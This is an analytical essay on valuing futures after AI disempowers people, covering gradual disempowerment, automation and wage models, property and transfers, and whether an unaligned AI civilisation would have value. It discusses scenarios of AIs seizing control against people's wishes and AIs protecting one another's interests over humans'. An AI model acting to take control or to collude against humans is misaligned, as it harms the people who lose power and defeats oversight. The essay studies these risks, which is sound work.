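People could end up in class B (comfortable but powerless) or class C (poor and marginalised) without anyone attacking them. A valuation of their lives has to start with how they lost their influence, because that would affect how well they lived afterwards.

### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because none of these systems could run without human work and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI took over the work, people would lose the protection this dependence gives them, and deliberate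 steering would become harder too.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A nurse can buy coffee at a café because a hospital pays her. If machines did her work for less, her wages would go to whoever owned the machines, and businesses would start making what those owners wanted.

This outcome can happen even if no manager wants it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Training a doctor takes years, while anyone with enough computers can copy a program. Employers also owe minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Once students and companies expect machines to acquire a skill soon, they stop paying for people to learn it, so fewer people can compete with the machines when they arrive.

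Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a world where people keep getting richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The first is close to class B and the second to class C. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the path to absolute disempowerment, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. In 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that people would go extinct by gradually handing over control.

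Culture has depended on people as well. A belief could harm those who held it, but if it ruined whole communities, it tended to disappear with them. AIs that write, recommend and read material could keep an idea in circulation regardless of its effect on people. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these conversations and articles entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

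Human culture might still flourish in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues compare its position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within their countries even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given people leverage. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep the police loyal. Automated police would not refuse, and good enough surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AIs to draft laws and explain what the laws mean.

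Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government might not correct a failing economy, because influence between them runs in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income can also create a new weakness, because people then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them.

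The argument assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If a war or a shortage of chips halted progress while companies still needed most workers, people would keep much of their leverage. People might also act early, while their votes and work still count. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Limits on AI would mean giving up wealth, so companies would try to get around them, and countries that adopted them could fall behind others.

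### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. A government that sells oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port, and better schools bring it no extra revenue. Economists call the poverty and slow growth common in such countries the "resource curse". Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the loss of any incentive to invest in people once governments and companies earn their money from AI. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse because oil runs out and oil states still need human officials and soldiers.

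They reject the objection that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a jobless parent can't pay for a school, and a state that doesn't need educated workers has little reason to fund one.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that governments with the same kind of income can behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think that rulers set welfare policy according to the threats they see to their power. If they are right, AI could remove one reason for generosity, because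 a ruler with automated police has less to fear from the public.

Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A country with strong institutions might share the wealth from AI in the same way. However, oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so Norway still needs its taxpayers and has never had to share a windfall with citizens whose work it didn't need.

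The powerful institutions in this account are mostly companies and states, and Drago and Laine expect people to run them at least for a while. The AIs could all do exactly what their owners want. A world where a few people own obedient AIs and everyone else is poor would be terrible but still under human control, so its value belongs in F, the value of the future under human control. It would belong in U, the value under unaligned AI, only if AIs with unintended goals came to make the decisions.

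### Wages when machines can do every job

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The AI gives up one report for every meal it cooks, but the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If the person cooks and sells each meal for half a report, an hour's work earns five reports instead of one. The AI also gains, because it gives up half a report for each meal instead of a whole one.

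The same numbers also limit the person's pay. The AI won't trade more than one report for a meal, because it could cook the meal itself by giving up one report. An hour of human cooking therefore can't earn more than a tenth of what an hour of the AI's time is worth. If competing companies can run as many copies of the AI as they like for one cent an hour, the person earns at most a tenth of a cent an hour.

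Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would on their own. On their own they would need land to grow food, so the guarantee is worth very little to people without land.

#### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and assume machines take over the simplest first. Wages initially rise, because the economy produces more and people must still do the remaining tasks. Later, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and wages fall.

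Investment, by contrast, raises wages, because adding machines to do the automated tasks makes human labor more valuable in the remaining ones. Wages therefore depend on what *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) calls a race between automation and capital accumulation. When no human-only tasks are left, an extra worker adds only as much to output as an extra machine, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

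| Simulation | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, leaving a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
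| Business as usual with a fixed resource, such as minerals | The same share of remaining tasks each year | Peak after about 10 years, then fall |

The last simulation shows that wages can fall even if some tasks always remain for people. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital.

Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing. But customers or governments would have to prefer human workers and have the money to hire them, and they may not if AIs control most spending.

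#### Why Restrepo is more optimistic

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can do every job, but finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. In his model, computing power is limited and replacing a worker uses some of it, so wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. People could still earn well if their work was hard to replicate.

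His argument for a lower limit on wages is a thought experiment in which a small group of workers sets up a zone without AGI and produces as much per person as people did before AGI. A competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output, so moving this group into the zone can't raise the total. They must already contribute at least as much outside the zone, and in a competitive market they earn what they contribute. The result applies to workers as a whole, and some could still earn less than before.

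People's share of income nonetheless falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight billion brains therefore perform at most about 10²⁸, whereas the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

The thought experiment works only if no inputs besides compute and human skill are scarce. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to compete with the AI economy for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources and that combined income from wages and land would still rise. That total could rise, however, without benefiting people who own no land.

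#### Why Barnett expects wages to fall below subsistence

Land is central to the pessimistic case. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, uses the equation

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and W is land or another resource that investment cannot increase. The wage is the extra output from one more worker.

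Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AIs make the labour force a thousand times larger. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6% of its former level, because a thousand times as many workers share the same factories. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls only to about 50%, and doubling A would restore it. A sudden increase in AI workers therefore lowers wages much more than the gradual effect of scarce land.

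Barnett thinks better technology may keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress runs out, adding more AIs will lower wages. In a world with only human workers, starvation would eventually make labour scarce and stop the fall. AIs may need less energy than people, so wages could keep falling even after people can't afford food.

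Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. Laws that protect human workers could prevent this, as could customers who prefer human workers.

These models mostly concern a world where machines can do everything, which could look very different from the next few years. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32% larger in 2030 because of AI. Compared with a world without AI, wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower, while other wages grow faster.

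### Living on capital or transfers

Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. The essay appeared on the blog of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and so has an interest in an optimistic forecast.

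Suppose people now receive all the world's income. After full automation, output is a thousand times larger, but people receive only 1% of it. Their income is then 10 times what it was (1,000 × 0.01). But if the price of land and energy has risen fiftyfold relative to other prices, that income buys only a fifth as much land and energy as before (10 ÷ 50).

Whether these people are comfortable depends on how much land and energy they need. If a household used to spend 10% of its income on them, the same amounts would now cost five times its old income, or half its new income. A household that used to spend 30% would need fifteen times its old income but has only ten. At these prices, a household can afford the same amounts only if it used to spend 20% or less of its income on them. Film and medicine might be almost free for both households, but the second would still have to give up some of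 its food, heating or living space.

An average also hides how unequally people own wealth. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of humanity received about 8.5% of income but owned only 2% of wealth. If all income in the example came from wealth, and ownership stayed this unequal, the poorer half would receive a little over twice its former income but could buy less than a twentieth as much land and energy as before.

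In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect inequality among people to keep growing. In the past, rich families that kept investing eventually had more tools than workers to use them, which lowered the return on tools and raised wages. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality. They suggest that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors could end up controlling all the galaxies.

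#### Could people keep what they own?

People's share of wealth could shrink even if every owner's rights were secure. In Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations, the economy eventually grows 18% a year. If people spent slightly more of their returns than other owners did, so that their wealth grew 17% a year, their share would halve about every 80 years, even though they would still be getting richer very quickly.

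Losing the property itself would be worse for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve property rights. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that capital doesn't secure power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations after others had overtaken them, so their history is better evidence for a future in class B than for one in class C.

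AIs might also have their own reasons to respect property. If they traded with one another, they would need secure ownership, and a rule that let the strong take from the weak could later be used against any of them. This gives people some protection, but it might not be reliable. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts among owners while denying slaves any property. AIs could likewise protect one another's property without protecting people's.

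Transfers are the other source of income. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind its competitors. By a rough calculation from the numbers in Korinek and Suh's model, giving people 1% of output would slow growth from 18% to 17.5% a year if all the money would otherwise have been invested. After a century, a competitor that paid nothing would have an economy about 50% larger. If the money came from what rich owners would have spent on themselves, growth would not slow. Competition therefore makes transfers harder to sustain but does not rule them out.

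Rich democracies already support many people who don't work. They pay pensions to the old and educate children at public expense. Pessimists can explain much of this by self-interest, since pensioners vote, workers expect to grow old and children will one day pay taxes. Governments also support people with severe lifelong disabilities, though often not generously. Self-interest explains this less easily, because these people may never pay much tax and are too few to decide many elections.

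This suggests that people will pay to help others without expecting anything in return. But these voters are human, and many have disabled relatives or friends. AIs with unintended goals might run a government without any such sympathies. The example of democracies is most encouraging if people set up the transfers while they still hold power and can make those transfers hard to abolish.

### Wellbeing without work

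Even if people kept a good income, they might miss having a job. Restrepo worries that work would no longer make them feel needed. He writes that "we would not be missed" after AGI, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

Unemployed people usually report lower life satisfaction than people with jobs, and the loss of income explains only part of the difference. But *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), which used German survey data, found that people who went from long-term unemployment into retirement became substantially more satisfied, although they had no job before or after. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. The most likely explanation is that others expect unemployed people to work but don't expect pensioners to.

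Basic income trials test the effect of giving people money without conditions. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. In a survey, they rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in a control group, but fewer than a third of either group replied. The American organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had disappeared by the second. In a German trial whose results were published in 2025, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and were more satisfied than a comparison group.

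The trials provide limited evidence about life without work. The Germans kept working about 40 hours a week, and the Americans worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. The recipients also knew that the payments would end, so giving up a career would have been risky.

Retirement is a closer comparison, because it can last for decades and nobody expects a pensioner to look for a job. If AI did all the work, the stigma of unemployment might disappear in the same way. But pensioners can usually look back on a working life, unlike a generation that grew up without jobs. The evidence gives some reason to think that people with secure incomes could live well without paid work. It can't show how people would cope with losing power, because none of these groups had lost the right to vote or lived under a government that could manage without people.

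### A valuation in three parts

The value of a life in class B or C can be divided into material welfare, security, and a say over one's life. It can be measured on a personal scale, separate from the value scale for whole futures. On the personal scale, 0 is as bad for a person as dying now, and 1 is as good as the life that person would have had under human control. Lotteries between these two outcomes can fix the points in between. If someone would accept at most a 10% risk of immediate death to exchange a life without power for the life under human control, the life without power is worth 0.9.

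Material welfare includes health, housing and everything else that income buys. A person in class B might lose none of it, and could gain if AIs were better at curing diseases than a civilisation run by people. A person in class C could lose most of what makes life good. The analyst should measure material welfare by what a person can buy, as in the example of land and energy, because income figures alone can be misleading.

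#### Security

Comfort is worth less if it may not last. If people have a 1% chance each year of permanently losing the law or goodwill that protects them, the chance that they are still protected after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The table below shows how this changes the value of a comfortable life without power for someone who would otherwise live another hundred years. All the values are invented. A year with protection is worth 0.9, as in the lottery above, and a year after losing it is worth 0.1.

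| Chance of losing protection each year | Chance of still having it after a century | Average years with protection | Value of the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 37% | 63 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 19 | 0.25 |

In this example, having no say takes away 0.1, but a 1% yearly risk takes away another 0.3. An assessment of people's comfort that ignores how long it will last could miss the largest part of the loss.

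An analyst who is unsure of the yearly risk that protection will end, and uses the average risk instead, will underestimate how likely protection is to last. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, which averages 1%. Protection then has about a 53% chance of surviving a century and a 42% chance of surviving two, compared with 37% and 13% if the risk were exactly 1%. Most of the long-lasting cases are those where the risk was low from the start. Expected security therefore depends heavily on the chance that some arrangement is very stable, such as one in which an AI has a lasting concern for people.

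#### A say over one's life

People in class B might still be free to choose where to live, whom to marry and how to spend their days, with more time and money than most people have now. Few people today have much influence over their country, since one vote among millions almost never decides an election. On this view, a person loses little by living in a society that people no longer govern.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a darker future, in which people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can neither understand nor influence. People in class B wouldn't necessarily be confined or slaughtered, as farm animals are. But like the cattle, they would lack a power that voters have today. When a policy harms millions of voters, they can act together to change it, even though none of them could do so alone.

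Political power is valuable partly because it provides security. If an analyst has already reduced the value of a life because its protection may fail, subtracting that danger again for the lack of a vote would count the same risk twice. One way to avoid this is to ask what people would give up for a say if they were certain the AIs would always treat them well. Some would give up nothing, while others would accept a real sacrifice to govern themselves.

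Their answers may not settle the matter if AIs influence what people want. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that even people who struggle to afford necessities might have plenty of engaging virtual worlds and drugs that make them feel good. These people might say they were perfectly content. If they were sincere, someone who thinks that only experience matters could accept what they said. But someone who values choosing one's own life would want to know whether they had been free to develop different wishes, and would count contentment that AIs had engineered as worth less.

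Few people would consider a safe and comfortable life without power as bad for them as death. Someone who did would accept almost any risk of dying to regain power.

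## Valuing a civilisation of AIs with goals of their own

Distant galaxies account for most of the value scale, so an unaligned future's score depends mainly on whether a civilisation of AIs would be valuable in its own right.

### Moral patients and good goals

In a 2018 essay, Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient, able to suffer or flourish, from whether its goals would be good to fulfil. Either can be true without the other. An unconscious AI could fill galaxies with happy beings if training happened to give it that goal, and a conscious AI that loved its work could fill them with paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal in this debate.

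Christiano thinks an AI's goals matter more in the long run than its own experience, because an AI in control of the reachable universe decides what happens to all the matter in it, and its experience may be a tiny part of the result. He told one reader that if an AI wanted to build some kind of object, and those objects happened to have good experiences, the total value would probably still be too small to matter, because nobody would be trying to make those experiences numerous or good.

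He worries that people who argue for treating AIs kindly will end up arguing that AIs should have whatever they want. We can care about a violent man's suffering without concluding that he should run the country.

Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI successors whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects that they are thinking of AIs as children, who grow up and make strange new art. He finds it just as realistic to compare AIs to the companies we create, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some odd equivalent of profit. Such a company might have moral value, but that is far from obvious. He says neither analogy is accurate, and offers the second mainly to show how much people's feelings about AI successors depend on the first.

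Companies will also be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic. An AI with the goals of the automated PepsiCo might appear more human than most humans, and anyone who doubted it would look heartless. People have also often been terrible to creatures that deserved better, and Christiano acknowledges that we could do the same to AIs. To avoid both mistakes, he proposes finding out what kind of minds we are building before deciding how much to trust them with.

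### Barnett's argument on the total view

Barnett's 2024 essay is more hopeful about unaligned AIs. His argument about the total view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On the total view, it does not matter in itself whether the beings who get what they want are people or AIs.
2. Unaligned AIs may well be conscious, and would then gain something from achieving their goals.
3. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, so a future under human control would not be aimed at that either.
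4. There is therefore no strong reason to expect more welfare from aligned AI than from unaligned AI.

He concludes that, on the total view, the value of alignment research is very uncertain and could plausibly be about zero. He still supports it for the sake of people alive today.

Barnett illustrates the second premise with a luxury watch. Wanting one seems no nobler than wanting a paperclip, yet we think getting the watch is good for the buyer. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might enjoy each new paperclip in the same way, and that enjoyment would be real even though the goal is arbitrary.

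Almost everyone who accepts the total view would accept the first premise, but it supports less than it seems to. Someone can be impartial about who is happy and still care what they do with their power. Soares makes a similar point by imagining a powerful species of alien ant-people about to wipe out a gentler species on a planet they control. Someone who cares about both species has strong reason to want the ant-people stopped. Some people care about all beings, but nothing guarantees that their successors will.

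### Would the AIs be conscious?

Barnett thinks consciousness arises fairly easily in complex minds. If octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, then consciousness probably evolved at least twice, because their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. He adds that the leading theories describe consciousness in terms of how a system handles information. Global workspace theory, for example, identifies conscious states with information that the brain broadcasts to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could do the same.

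Soares, in the 2022 essay he wrote with Bensinger, treats human consciousness as an accident of our evolution. He uses an imaginary time machine to show that a system can steer the world without experiencing anything. The machine tries a random series of actions, checks whether the world is full of paperclips, and if not, resets time and tries another. Although nothing in it thinks or feels, from outside it would look like a planner that foresaw every obstacle.

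No such machine could exist, and the example leaves open whether minds that work by reasoning could also lack experience. Soares also argues that our sense that a clever system must have experiences is poor evidence, since people see faces in clouds and feelings in stick figures. We also tend to assume that a creature that behaves as we do has the same inner response. Suppose every person silently said "I sneezed" after sneezing, and this mattered morally. A dog's sneeze would not show that the dog says it too, because the remark comes after the sneeze and plays no part in causing it.

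Soares thought it about 90% likely that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. The chance that any single AI would be conscious could still be well above 1%, because it also depends on the remaining 10%. If nearly all AIs would be conscious in the case where he is wrong, the chance for a single AI is about 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or roughly 11%. Soares says his main uncertainty is about whether his whole picture is right.

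The octopus is better evidence about evolved animals than about AIs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett, pointed out that an animal has to learn and act with the same brain. Pain and pleasure may have evolved because they let animals learn while acting. When engineers train a neural network, a separate program measures the errors and adjusts the connections, and the network never receives the measurement as an input. Pain might therefore serve no purpose in such a system. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something like this is right, but said he had made the number up.

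Surveys suggest that experts take conscious AI seriously but disagree about when it will arrive. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers when AI with subjective experience would exist. Their median estimates were a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists, including philosophers and forecasters, whose median estimates were 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. In early 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities published a model that combines many theories of consciousness. Its results counted against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively.

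None of these figures is the probability that Barnett's second premise depends on, because the survey forecasts would come true if one laboratory built one conscious program. The AIs that took over might be built quite differently, and might later redesign themselves, for example to remove feelings that slowed them down.

Some philosophers doubt that consciousness is the right test. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, asks whether a being can have moral standing even if its life cannot go better or worse for it. He draws on Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which is about helping others, and the morality of respect, which covers other things we owe them. For example, we may owe it to a person not to override her decisions, even when overriding them would leave her no worse off. If an unconscious AI could have a claim to respect, destroying or enslaving it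 might be wrong. But this claim would not raise its civilisation's value on the total view, so the analyst would have to record the wrong separately.

### Would people do any better?

Barnett supports his third premise by looking at how people behave. They protect wild habitats, even where buildings full of happy minds might produce more welfare. They are having fewer children, and usually prefer a small, rich population to a large, poor one. They create other conscious creatures in great numbers mostly for food. Barnett expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that serve them are conscious would then depend on which kind of AI produces goods most efficiently. The same would be true if AIs were in charge, so he sees no reason to expect more conscious beings in one future than in the other.

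A critic who works on AI safety replied that nearly all the value will come from those who deliberately try to create it. People and their AI advisers will have a very long time to think about what makes a life good. Even if most of them never do, those who do could end up directing most of the resources. Suppose 10% of wealth belongs to people who want to do as much good as possible, and 90% to people who want to impress their neighbours. The second group will bid for land on Earth and the prettiest stars, because status depends on having what others can't. Computing power in a distant galaxy brings no status, so the first group can buy it cheaply.

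This is a reasonable account of how a few altruists could matter a great deal, but it works only if the other owners are willing to sell. If status came to depend on who owned the most galaxies, altruists would have to outbid the status seekers. The altruists would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what is good. The critic himself guessed that two groups could both try to create the best possible experiences and still, by one group's standards, differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same resources.

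Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts as well. On the total view, an intensely good experience that an AI gives itself is worth as much as the same experience given to someone else out of kindness. The critic agreed that each experience would be worth as much but thought there would be too few of them. About ten billion people, however happy, would use a negligible part of the universe unless someone wanted to create more people. There could be far more AIs than people, but the critic expected training to give them goals about the outside world instead of a desire for experiences of their own.

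Shah used a toy model to explain why he would still favour people over AIs. In the model, there are a million possible sets of moral values, all expressible in concepts that humans and AIs share. People hold a random selection of these sets, and AIs hold another. Shah knows that his own values are among those people hold, because he is a person, but he doesn't know whether AIs hold them too.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are a million possible sets of values and people hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's. If people divide resources equally among those sets, Shah's values receive a thousandth. If AIs also hold 1,000 sets and divide resources the same way, his values have a one in a thousand chance of being included and receiving a thousandth. Their expected share is therefore a millionth. The AIs might care more about his values than people do, but he has no reason to expect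 it.

The model exaggerates the gap if AIs learn their values from people. Barnett thinks they will, because companies train them on human writing and then reward them for acting helpfully. In 2024 he guessed that GPT-4, then a leading language model, was already more utilitarian than the average person. He also thought AIs might lack some of the intuitions that stop people from maximising welfare. Shah replied that they might equally lack the intuitions that make people care about welfare. A utilitarian would have no reason to favour an AI that lacked both kinds of intuition.

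By this point Barnett and Shah were partly talking about different AIs. Barnett's "unaligned" AI is what companies would build if alignment researchers quit but engineers kept training AIs to behave well. Shah thought that might mean alignment had gone pretty well. Such an AI may never seize power, in which case it has no bearing on U, the value of a future under unaligned AI.

If AIs took control against people's wishes, their training would have failed to make them unwilling to do so, which would be some evidence that it had failed in other ways too. A well-behaved chatbot is therefore the wrong sample for estimating how kind those AIs would be. The evidence of other failures would be weaker if people lost control gradually, through trade and law, because an AI could take part in that without wanting to overrule anyone.

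### By-products and deliberate good

Much of the dispute between Barnett and his critics comes down to two quantities. Let s be the share of resources that those in control deliberately use to create as much good as possible. Let d be the average value of each unit of the remaining resources, compared with a unit used in that way. The value of the future is then

V = s + (1 − s) × d

The second term is by-product value, good that arises as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

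The size of d depends on what share of resources goes to conscious minds and how good their lives are. If 1% of the remaining resources ran conscious minds, and each produced a tenth as much value as a mind designed to flourish, d would be 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If all of those resources ran conscious minds, and each produced half as much value as such a mind, d would be 0.5.

In the table below, people deliberately use 30% of resources for good and AIs use 5%. All the numbers are illustrative.

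| By-product value (d) | Human control (s = 0.30) | Unaligned AI (s = 0.05) | AI future as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.051 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.145 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 81% |

With each side's motives held fixed, the AIs' future is worth about a sixth as much as people's if by-products are nearly worthless, but the two futures are almost equally valuable if by-products are worth half as much as deliberate good. So Barnett and his critics could agree about how selfish people are and still reach opposite conclusions.

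The ratio overstates the change for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. That decision depends on the difference in value between the two futures, F − U, which here is 0.25 × (1 − d). As d rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the difference falls from about 0.25 to 0.125, so preventing a takeover would still be worth about half as much as before.

The table also assumes that by-products are equally valuable in both futures, which may not be true. People might insist on unconscious machines to avoid the moral problem of making conscious beings work for them. Or they might create conscious workers and treat them badly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. This is because developers keep AIs safe by testing them under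 false pretences, rewriting their goals and shutting them down, each of which would be a grave thing to do to a person.

If d were 0.1 under human control, people's future would be worth 0.37. The AIs' future would be worth more only if their d were above about 0.34, so their by-products would have to be more than three times as valuable as people's. That is possible if the AIs are conscious and enjoy what they do. If d were only 0.001 under human control, the AIs' by-products would have to be about 260 times as valuable as people's.

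The formula also favours the AIs by counting everything they do to create good at full value, though their idea of good might be poor. Suppose the critic is right that two such ideas can differ a hundredfold in value. The AIs' deliberate 5% would then be worth only 0.0005. With d at 0.001, their whole future would be worth about 0.0015, or one two-hundredth of people's. With d at 0.5, it would still be worth about 0.48, because hardly any of its value came from deliberate attempts to create good. The question of value fragility is how quickly value falls as an AI's idea of good departs from ours.

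Whether AIs can be conscious affects the two terms differently, as Christiano's distinction implies. If they can't, their own lives have no by-product value, and d may be close to zero. But an unconscious AI could still devote its 5% to creating conscious beings, provided that some kind of physical system can be conscious. A low probability of AI consciousness is therefore a much bigger problem for Barnett's argument than for the hope that some AIs will have good goals. If the AIs' industry contained more suffering than happiness, d would be negative, which would lower both columns.

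#### A published guess

People have published very few estimates of how valuable such a civilisation would be. In 2024 the alignment researcher Eric Neyman asked others in the field whether, by their own values, a world with misaligned AI would be worth roughly nothing. One replied that human control would lose about a third of the value of a future in which he personally was in charge. He said he was probably less keen on the values of AIs, "such that it's more like 1/9 of the value".

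He most likely meant that AI control keeps a ninth of the value. But the previous sentence was about how much value is lost, so a reader could take him to mean that AI control loses a ninth. AIs would then do better than people, which contradicts his remark about being less keen on their values. It is also unclear whether the ninth is measured against his own control or human control. If it is measured against his own, human control is worth 0.67 and AI control 0.11, so people's future is six times as good as the AIs'. If it is measured against human control, AI control is worth 0.67 ÷ 9, or about 0.07, and people's future is nine times as good.

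He called the numbers "incredibly unconfident" and left out any gains from trade with distant civilisations. The numbers also measure the future by what he would value after reflection, which may differ from what the total view values. Still, they show that someone who works to prevent takeover can give an unaligned future a value well above zero. He expected more than half of all resources under human control to go towards goals that people had arrived at through careful reflection, a higher share than the 30% in the table.

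### Which unaligned AIs would make good successors?

Christiano's guess that a flourishing unaligned AI would recover 25% of the lost value is an average over AIs that might differ enormously. He wanted to know which ones we could trust with the universe. He started from the golden rule. If our civilisation met another, he would not want us to ruin it for our own benefit, because we would not want it to ruin us. An unaligned AI might be in a similar position, since we decide whether it exists.

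He described an extreme case to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In it, we simulate a planet like Earth and wait for intelligent life to evolve there. Just before its inhabitants reach our level of technology, we tell them they are in a simulation and give them control of the real world. They would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than us, and would have less to fear from ecological disaster or from any AI they went on to build.

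If every civilisation in the universe did the same, each would give up its own planet and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better than each accepting a 10% chance of extinction. Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by keeping their own planet and taking someone else's as well. To prevent that, we would watch how the simulated people behaved and hand over control only if they would have made the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten passed the test, we would have to simulate about ten to find one that passed.

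Christiano calls this an implausible way to build an AI, and even completely insane. One reader objected that we would have to predict how aliens would act in situations we could not fully simulate, which might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also test the aliens under many conditions and ask some of them for help.

If the example is persuasive, it is because the successors have a history like ours, which today's AIs lack. Engineers select AIs for predicting text and completing tasks, not for surviving and raising young in groups. Soares thinks that evolved aliens are more likely than AIs to be conscious and to share some of our values. He also thinks that letting AIs compete and reproduce in a closed digital environment would not change this, because it would leave out most of what shaped us. Barnett would answer that AIs learn from billions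 of pages written by people, which gives them a closer connection to us than any alien would have. But he accepts that learning what people value is different from valuing it.

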